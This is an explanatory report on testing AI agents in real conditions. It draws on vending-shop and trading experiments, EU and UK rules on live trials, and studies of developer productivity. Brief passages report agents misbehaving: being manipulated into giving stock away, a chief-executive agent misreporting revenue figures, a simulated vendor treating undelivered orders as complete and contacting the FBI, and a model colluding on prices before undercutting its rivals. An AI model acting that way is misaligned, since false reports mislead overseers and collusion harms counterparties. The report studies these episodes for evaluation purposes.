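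The shop lost money, most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and then priced them below cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and gave other items away. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, the agent said it would end discount codes but brought them back within days.

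Finances improved in the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), states that the changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and it gives the results as charts without an overall total. The Decoder describes heavy weekly losses in April and May, followed by consistent profits from October. The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

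Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. Counting only discounts would have made the chief executive look much better than it was. Its own figures were also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

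It's hard to tell what made the shop profitable, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and procedures, and also opened more locations. Anthropic considers mandatory price checks one of the most effective changes, which is plausible, but there was no comparison shop to test it. Wilder and Zhou note that a before-and-after comparison can mistake an existing trend for the effect of a new system. Anthropic identified one such trend among its employees, who had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals.

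The employees were unusual customers, since they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. This probably made the early losses worse than they would have been in an ordinary office. But employees also helped. When the agents were about to agree to a contract on the future price of onions, an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. Ordinary customers would seldom try to buy tungsten cubes below cost or save the shop from a legal mistake. The insurer's test would also involve unrepresentative customers if it tried its agent on its own staff's claims.

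Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they too got the agent to give away stock. This confirmed a weakness with outsiders, but the reporters were also trying to find one. Andon Labs has run more machines, seven by August 2025, but all were at AI companies or companies close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*.

Andon Labs' simulated version of the business, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives a better idea of how much luck affects such results. It gave each model $500 and ran it five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended with $476. In one run, it treated deliveries as complete before they had arrived, decided to close the business and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. A trial with one real shop might have gone as well as the best run or as badly as the worst.

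The newer Vending-Bench 2 also uses five runs, each covering a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI. In another version, models run competing machines, so each model's score depends partly on its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, but its result might have been different against other opponents. *AutoVend* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well, and that newer simulations also measure progress and trace profits and losses to particular actions.

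### What a single run can prove

Project Vend is an example of an *open-world evaluation*, in which an agent attempts a long task in realistic conditions, sometimes only once, and researchers study the logs closely. In another example, from Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built an iPhone app that Apple published. The logs also record that people had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent lost track of its login details. Building and submitting the app cost $25, while checking Apple's queue for ten days cost about $975. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to do the checks.

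One success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, with the help it received. This is useful as an early warning. Apple, for instance, now knows that it may have to deal with large numbers of apps submitted by agents. But one success doesn't show that an agent is reliable, because an agent that succeeds only one time in ten could have succeeded on that attempt. One failure is also weak evidence, since the same agent might succeed the next day.

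It takes many runs to rank systems. If two agents each succeed half the time and each tries once, there is a 50% chance that only one will succeed. Telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one, with the same statistical power as the claims trial, takes about 90 runs of each agent. At $1,000 a run, the 180 runs would cost $180,000.

### Alpha Arena

The company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest that ranked six AI models trading with real money. Each model got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks, with the same instructions and data, and nobody could intervene. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that live trading includes fees, execution problems and opponents that a simulation would miss.

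The season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the models lost $17,702 of the original $60,000. The reported losses vary by source. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, while the balance ForkLog gives implies 59%.

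The models made many decisions but far fewer independent bets. In one example from Nof1, Claude held the same Bitcoin position through 443 consecutive checks, which amounted to one bet. Borrowing let Claude hold about $67,000 of Bitcoin with an account worth $10,259, so a 1% change in the price moved the account by about 6.5%. A few such price changes could decide the ranking.

Suppose two trading agents' daily returns vary independently, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and one agent's average return is half a point a day higher. That advantage is enough to double an account in about five months, but a test would need more than four years of trading to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

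The ranking changed in the next season. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions, and that GPT-5.1 came second. Their predecessors had finished in the last two places. The newer models may have improved, but the season also included more data and American shares, with $320,000 at stake. Four competitions are better evidence than one, but they ran over the same two weeks, so favourable markets could have helped in all of them.

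Nof1 acknowledges the small sample, the short period and the possible role of luck, and it doesn't claim to have found a permanent winner. It also found that trivial changes to the instructions had large effects. The contest is more informative about habits, such as how often a model bets on falling prices, than about which model is best, because habits show up repeatedly. Similarly, an insurer can learn from a month of live claims that an agent asks for too many receipts, but it would need much longer to learn which of two agents costs less.

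### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared models in a market for employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without further human involvement. Each employee had a $100 budget. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only the 186 deals in Run A, worth just over $4,000, took effect.

In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the same items appeared in every run, it could compare the two models far more fairly than a trading contest can. On average, people represented by Opus earned $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. But people in the same market affect each other, since only one person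 can buy a given bicycle. The two mixed markets therefore provide less evidence than 69 independent participants would.

Participants knew that their agents' deals would lead to real exchanges. They could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but didn't know which run's deals would be carried out or how the runs differed. Anthropic told them after they had rated the results of all four runs in a survey. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. That difference could easily be due to chance, so participants may not have noticed that a weaker model cost them money.

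Economists use a similar method when they ask people to make many choices and pay out on one chosen at random. Any choice might count, so participants have a reason to take each one seriously, and the experiment costs much less than paying for them all. The incentive is weaker, though, because with four choices, £1 offered on any one of them is worth only 25p on average. The method also assumes that people treat each choice as if it were the only one, which they may not do if they spread their risks across choices.

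Participants in Project Deal also didn't know which run was real, but Anthropic doesn't report choosing Run A at random. A participant who guessed the real run could have ignored the others. Choosing it at random after the markets closed would have made it impossible to predict. The incentive also mainly affected the instructions people gave at the start, because the agents did the bargaining.

The insurer could use the same idea to compare two vendors. Both agents would propose a settlement for every claim in the trial, and a random draw would then decide which proposal took effect. Neither vendor would know in advance which of its proposals would be used, so it couldn't save its best work for those claims. This works for a single decision but not for a long exchange, since the customer replies to only one agent. Anthropic's participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and could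 easily shrug off a bad trade, while a policyholder with a flooded kitchen has not agreed to take that risk.

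## Legal limits on testing with real people

The law may require a policyholder's consent before an AI agent settles her claim in a trial, depending on where she lives and how the law classifies the agent. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on testing AI with real people, but most cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The UK has no equivalent law. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how insurers treat customers, applies its existing rules to AI and runs a programme for firms that want to test it. A British insurer that also covers homes in Ireland would have to follow both sets of rules, because the AI Act applies to foreign firms that use a system's output in the EU.

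### Where the AI Act draws the line

Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether a system has been placed on the market or put into service. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies it to a business for first use, or starts using it itself, for the system's intended purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before either event, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

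The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. Such a test doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets every condition in Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them. A trial that breaks one of the conditions loses this protection, even if the company calls it a pilot, and the company may have put the system into service without first doing what the Act requires.

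Article 60 also applies only before a system reaches the market. If the vendor already sells the same claims agent to other insurers in the EU, a new customer's trial probably counts as ordinary use, even if the insurer's purpose is to test the agent.

### Which of the insurer's tests count

| Step | Real-world testing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on past claims | No | The agent works on copies of closed files, away from the business |
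| Simulation in a technical sandbox | No | The definition excludes simulated environments |
| Shadow running | Unclear | The claims are live, but nobody uses the output |
| Pilot of 50 claims and limited live trial | Yes | The agent settles real customers' claims |
| Monitored full use | No | The insurer has put the agent into service |

It is unclear whether a shadow run meets the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions. The claims are live and arrive in a working office, but the agent's intended purpose is to settle claims, and in a shadow run it settles none. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the Act's safeguards exist because testing may have consequences for individuals. The agent's decisions in a shadow run have almost none, as long as they stay hidden. This suggests that a shadow run falls outside the definition, but the wording is inconclusive, so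 the provider of a high-risk system should ask the authorities before starting one.

Data protection law applies at every step, including tests on old claims. The claims contain names, addresses and sometimes health details, so the insurer needs a lawful basis for using them.

Handling household claims is probably not a high-risk use under the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and its insurance entry covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, not settling a claim for a burst pipe. Extra features could change this. Annex III also covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, so an agent that listened to customers' voices for signs of lying could become high-risk. An agent that the insurer used to rate individual handlers could too, because the list includes systems for evaluating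 workers.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so the insurer can't use it to test the household claims agent. Outside a regulatory sandbox, the live trial therefore can't meet the conditions that would stop it from counting as use. On a literal reading, the agent goes into service when it settles its first claim, however small and temporary the trial is.

The Act places few duties on systems like this one that aren't high-risk. Customers who deal directly with the agent must be able to tell that it is an AI system, and the insurer must support its staff in learning about AI. The EU's data protection law may matter more. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it generally gives that person a right to human review. Refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen would normally count as a significant effect.

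### If the agent were high-risk

Suppose the vendor adds the voice analysis and hasn't yet sold the agent in the EU. The vendor is then the *provider*, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and it has most of the duties under Article 60. The insurer is the *deployer*, which uses the system. The two must sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities.

The vendor first writes a real-world testing plan covering the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The vendor must also register the test in an EU database and keep the entry up to date. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk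 AI systems* reproduces the list of required details, which includes an identification number and the provider's contact details. A vendor outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. If the agent sends claims to a model hosted in another part of the world, the transfer needs legal safeguards.

The test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The vendor can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The insurer would need about 13,480 claims to distinguish a 5% error rate from 4%, which would take nearly seven months even if every customer took part. With the extension, 24,000 claims would arrive over the full 12 months, so at least 56% of customers would have to agree to take part.

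Qualified people from both companies must oversee the test, with enough training and power to do it properly. The authority can inspect without warning. The vendor has to report any serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or property. If the vendor can't deal with the problem at once, it must suspend the test. It remains liable for any damage the test causes.

People must also be able to effectively reverse and disregard the agent's decisions. Paying later does not effectively reverse a wrong refusal, which is another reason to have a handler approve refusals before they go out. The condition would be very hard to meet if the agent alone decided whether a family gets emergency accommodation that night.

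Every customer must give informed consent before taking part. Article 61 requires the vendor to explain, clearly and concisely:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long the customer's part will last
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or losing anything by it
- how to ask for the agent's decision to be reversed or disregarded
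- the test's registration number and whom to contact

Customers get a dated copy. Consent also has to be freely given, which is difficult when someone is waiting for money to mend a roof. The insurer should promise that refusing won't delay the claim, and must keep enough handlers on claims to honour that promise.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme, unlike the technical sandbox that keeps an agent away from real systems. The company agrees a plan with a public authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time with the authority's guidance. The Act describes these programmes as being for innovative AI systems and doesn't limit them to high-risk ones, so the company could apply to test the household claims agent. The authority must decide within three months of the application.

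The sandbox can include testing on real customers. Article 61's consent rules apply to tests under Article 60, so inside a sandbox the authority and the company agree on the safeguards themselves, which could include consent.

A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the test. It still has to compensate anyone it harms. At the end it receives a report on what it did and found, which can help it show that the system complies with the Act. A company testing under Article 60 gets neither the protection from fines nor the report.

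The insurer couldn't rely on Article 59, which lets companies in the sandbox reuse personal data that they collected for other purposes. The article covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy, transport and public services, and household insurance is not one of those fields. Even for the systems it covers, the processing can't lead to decisions about the people whose data it is.

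### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It kept the conditions on approval, consent and reversal. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and allowed member states to permit similar tests for a further group of products. It also gave countries until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, so an insurer that wants to use one may find that its country doesn't have one yet.

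The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't cover the rules on sandboxes and real-world testing, which are in a different chapter, but it does cover the section that classifies systems as high-risk. It is therefore debatable how strictly Article 60 binds a company that runs a test before December 2027.

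Until the delay ends, a company could apparently put an Annex III system straight into full use with fewer duties under the Act than if it first tested the system under Article 60. For a little over a year, the Act therefore gives companies a reason to skip the formal test, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme works through support and supervision. It is for firms with a mature prototype that they expect to release soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Participants get tailored help with governance, risk management and monitoring from the regulator and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. Firms at an earlier stage can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox.

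Seven firms joined in October 2025, among them NatWest, Monzo and Homeprotect, a home insurance brand. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight in April, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include investment support for customers, payments made by AI agents, and money laundering detection.

The FCA has said it would rely on existing frameworks rather than add regulations for AI, so a participating insurer should assume that it owes customers the same duties as any other insurer. FCA rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim during a test, the customer can complain in the usual way. Britain has no equivalent of Article 61, but data protection law requires the insurer to tell customers about significant decisions that computers make alone and to let them ask for a person to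 review those decisions.

No results yet show whether the programme makes testing safer. The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) reports 67 responses to the original proposal, but these were opinions about a plan. The FCA promised a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. The second group finishes testing by the end of that year, and the FCA intends to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Both publications will draw on firms that volunteered and that the FCA then selected, so readers may learn little from them about how a less careful firm would behave.

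### Whether consent and approval spoil the test

People often object that asking for consent biases the sample. Randomly assigning customers after they agree keeps the comparison between the agent and the handlers fair, but only for the kind of customer who agrees. Suppose 80% of customers with simple claims take part, but only 40% of those with complicated ones. Suppose also that the agent gets 1% of simple claims and 14% of complicated ones wrong, while the handlers get 2% and 10% wrong.

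| | Simple claims | Complicated claims | Agent's error rate | Handlers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who agree | 1,200 | 200 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| All customers | 1,500 | 500 | 4.25% | 4.0% |

The agent looks slightly better in the trial but would cost the insurer an extra £4,500 a month in full use. The insurer can correct the comparison by weighting the two kinds of claim by their normal share of the work. Weighting won't help if customers who refuse differ in a way the insurer hasn't recorded, such as writing less clearly. But handlers settle the refusers' claims anyway, so the insurer can check whether handlers make more mistakes on those than on similar claims from customers who agreed.

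Withdrawal is harder to correct, since customers can also demand the immediate deletion of their data. Suppose the agent gets 6% of 1,860 claims wrong, or about 112, and a quarter of those customers withdraw before an expert has read their files. The error rate would then appear to be 4.6%. Reviewing files quickly reduces this problem, and the insurer should report how many people withdrew from each group.

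Consent also changes how customers behave. People who know they are dealing with an experimental agent may try to trick it, as Anthropic's staff did with the office shop. They have also just read how to get a decision reversed, so the trial will probably produce more appeals than normal use.

The complaint about delay is weaker. If the agent would lower the error rate by one percentage point, a 30-day wait for approval would cost the insurer £18,000, and the trial itself takes months. A competent tester would do most of the work in the plan anyway. A better criticism is that the authority's silence counts as approval, so a plan can go ahead without anyone there having read it.

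These drawbacks of asking for consent seem acceptable when an agent decides real claims. The insurer can estimate much of the bias and adjust for it, but it can't give a family back the weeks they spent without a working kitchen because of a test they never agreed to. The case for individual consent is much weaker in a shadow run, because the handler's decision stands. The main advantage of a shadow run is also that it covers every claim, and using only volunteers would undermine that. The insurer could reasonably ask for consent in its household trial, even though Article 60 probably doesn't apply, and use the shadow run to measure how the agent does on claims from people who would refuse.

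## When workers' pay or jobs depend on the result

A customer can refuse to take part in a trial, but a claims handler usually has to work alongside it, knowing she could lose her job if the agent does well. She can influence the result without doing anything clearly dishonest. She may have some say over which claims enter the test, and she can work harder or more slowly than usual. If the insurer asks her to check the agent's decisions, she can be strict or lenient about the doubtful ones. If it asks for volunteers, she can decline, and if it sets a target, she can do whatever raises the number.

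The resulting bias can favour either the handlers or the agent. Suppose handlers double-check everything during the comparison with the agent and cut their error rate from 4% to 3%. An agent with a 4% error rate would then appear to cost an extra £18,000 a month, even though it matches the handlers' rate in an ordinary month. The insurer can check for this by having its experts also adjudicate claims that the same handlers settled before they heard about the test.

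### Rewarding the part that managers can count

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in the 1970s, holds that the more an organisation relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to track. The distortion of the work matters as much as the pressure to corrupt the number. If claims handlers believe the insurer is judging them on claims closed per day, they will start closing claims differently.

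In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this can happen even if nobody cheats. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Rewarding a measured task makes effort on it more valuable to her. If the tasks compete for her time or energy, she puts less effort into the ones that earn her nothing.

A simplified version has two tasks. Let x be the change in a handler's effort on closing claims, which the insurer can count, and y the change in her effort on checking policy wording, which it can't. Both are relative to what she would do on a flat salary. Changing her effort costs her:

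½x² + ½y² + γxy

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the two tasks compete. If the insurer pays a bonus of b for each extra unit of closing, she does best by choosing:

x = b/(1 − γ²) and y = −γb/(1 − γ²)

With b = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, she does two more units of closing and one fewer of checking. If a unit of checking is worth twice as much to the insurer as a unit of closing, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the insurer gets nothing for the bonus it paid.

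Ignoring workers' dislike of uncertain pay, the insurer's best bonus in the model is b = p − γq, where p is the value of a unit of closing and q is the value of a unit of checking. In this example, the best bonus is zero. More generally, an employer should offer weaker rewards for the work it can measure when it can measure less of the work that matters.

### Faster in their own estimation

People can also mislead a test while trying to be accurate. The clearest example comes from two experiments by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with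 and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. On a task that would take two hours without AI, they would believe they had spent 96 minutes when they had spent about 143. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

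The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is more likely to persist. They were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points even though nobody's job depended on the answer. An insurer that asks its claims handlers how much time a tool saves them could get equally inaccurate answers, even if the handlers are honest.

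The design ruled out several other explanations for the slowdown. Screen recordings showed only three uses of AI in 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Hourly pay rewards people for reporting more hours, but on the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% using recorded times and 24% using reported times. The developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

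Defining the tasks in advance also mattered. With AI, the developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work, although that difference could be due to chance. A manager counting lines of code would have seen an improvement, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. People may use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before it made them quick. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and judged both claims exaggerated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts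 may well be overrepresented.

### Developers who kept tasks back

METR's second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

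| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. But 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

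METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A lower rate gives people less reason to put up with an unpleasant condition, so it probably made the selection worse. Because the pay and the tools changed together, METR can't tell from the data how much each contributed. METR thinks, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

METR believes developers were probably getting a larger speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimate is likely a lower bound. It considers the data very weak evidence of how large the increase was.

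The lower bound depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since developers there were wrong about whether AI helped them. If developers withheld tasks that AI would only have seemed to speed up, the bias is smaller than it looks. Still, a developer is unlikely to confuse two hours with 20, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

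Suppose the insurer tries a version of the agent that helps handlers instead of replacing them. In 100 hours of ordinary work, handlers spend 60 hours on simple claims, where the tool saves 10% of the time, and 40 hours on complicated ones, where it saves 50%. The true saving is 6 + 20 = 26 hours, or 26%. If handlers keep half of the complicated work out of the test, it covers only 80 hours, and the measured saving is 6 + 10 = 16 hours, or 20%.

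| Work that enters the test | Hours without the tool | Hours saved | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Half of the complicated work withheld | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| All of the complicated work withheld | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Half of the simple work withheld | 70 | 23 | 33% |

Handlers could produce the 20% figure for opposite reasons. Some may like the tool so much that they keep hard claims out of the test to avoid having to do them without it, as developers in METR's study did with their tasks. Others may fear the tool and keep out the claims where it does best. The last row shows the effect an enthusiastic team leader could have by leaving out work where the tool saves little.

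The bias in METR's experiment may be smaller than in this example, because 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were missing.

Weighting the two kinds of claim by their normal shares, as in the consent example, brings the 20% back to 26% only if the withheld claims resemble the others of their kind. Suppose the tool saves 70% on half of the complicated work and 30% on the other half, and handlers withhold the half where it saves 70%. The test then shows a saving of 15%, and reweighting raises it only to 18%.

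### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some employers now require staff to use AI, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the project.

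The company reached the target in the tenth month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2 a month in early 2025.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. All the developers had the same target, so any pressure that affected them equally cancels out. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the rise came from changes across the whole organisation, which could include better models, new habits and the target itself.

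Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. The same method gives an average increase of about 22% over all the months after a developer adopted AI. Two alternative methods give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these alternatives understate an effect that grows with experience. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so busy developers may simply have used it more.

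Good evidence suggests that the extra pull requests contained real work. The number of pull requests changed by only about 10% around the date of the email, and the larger gains followed each developer's own use of AI. If developers had been padding their numbers, the rise should have come soon after the email and among everyone. The median length of a pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have reduced it. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

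Other evidence suggests that the number came to measure something different. Longer pull requests may contain wordier code. The additional bug fixes may repair faults in AI-written code. The data can't show this directly, but developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging such code.

Reviewing changed more clearly. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this, because the target rewarded writing code but not checking it. But overload would produce the same pattern, and pull requests across the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

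The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss slower damage such as code that nobody understands. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The company seems to have got much more code from its developers, but the doubling doesn't show that they became twice as productive. He and colleagues accept this limit, and say their checks are evidence against gaming but don't establish the value of the added code.

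### From activity to finished products

Evaluators can judge a count of activity by following the work to the end of the process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

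| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI therefore appears to raise output by 180% if output is measured in commits, but by 30% if it is measured in releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

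Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between activity and output to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. The pattern also spans too many developers for a single company's target to explain it, so a large gap doesn't prove that workers are gaming a metric. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 companies, where coding gains from AI didn't fully carry through to software output. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time at those companies rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

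The GitHub ratios may not apply to the company in He and colleagues' study, which sells a continuously updated service. But they are a reason for an insurer to be careful about counting drafts. If a tool doubles the number of settlement letters handlers draft, but the same two supervisors have to approve them all, customers may not get their money any sooner. The insurer should count correctly settled claims and the hours of everyone who worked on them.

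### Workers as graders and trainers

Experienced handlers know the work well enough to grade the agent, but they also have the most reason to want it to fail. Suppose the agent and the handlers both have a true error rate of 4%, and the graders can see who made each decision. Another 6% of the agent's decisions are acceptable but debatable, and the graders mark one in six of those as errors, which raises its apparent error rate to 5%. If they also forgive a quarter of their colleagues' errors, the handlers' apparent rate falls to 3%. The agent now seems to cost the insurer £36,000 a month more than the staff, although the graders have graded only about 1% of each side's decisions unfairly.

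A grader who hopes for promotion under the manager who chose the agent could produce the same gap in the opposite direction. Paying graders per file rewards speed and makes them more likely to accept whatever looks plausible.

Handlers may also help train the agent by correcting its drafts or writing down how they make decisions. Much of what they know is not in any manual. Becker and colleagues report that programmers in the first METR trial often said AI lacked undocumented knowledge of their projects. If a handler keeps quiet about how she recognises an inflated repair bill, the agent will perform worse, and the test results will show this as a weakness of the agent.

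METR's experiments can't show how strongly the fear of losing a job affects people who train or grade a system. The developers were volunteers, and many were testing tools they wanted to keep, so the insurer's handlers may behave differently.

### Remedies and their limits

Listing the tasks before assigning them stops people from redefining the work once they know which group it is in. METR did this in both experiments, but in the second, developers withheld tasks before they made the list, which this method can't prevent. The insurer can guard against this more easily because every claim passes through its computer system. It can draw claims from the complete queue, then compare the test set with the queue to see what is missing. It should also check for claims that handlers reclassified or delayed to keep them out of the draw.

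METR has considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but the no-AI group would be even less attractive to join, and the study would need more participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that instead gave everyone the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, and eight hours of working time. The pilot randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

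Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI or could withhold a task. But the pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also covered only one task, which is little evidence about a whole job.

The live trial counts every claim in its assigned group, which removes the advantage of dropping difficult cases but also includes claims on which handlers didn't use the tool. If a tool saves 26% when handlers use it, but they use it on only 80% of the claims assigned to it, the trial will show a saving of about 21%. That is the right figure for deciding whether to buy the tool if handlers' habits stay the same, but it understates what the tool could save if they used it on every assigned claim.

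The insurer should also account for missing results by reporting the full range of possible error rates. If it assigns 400 claims to the agent, finds 20 errors and never gets a verdict on another 10, the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 7.5%.

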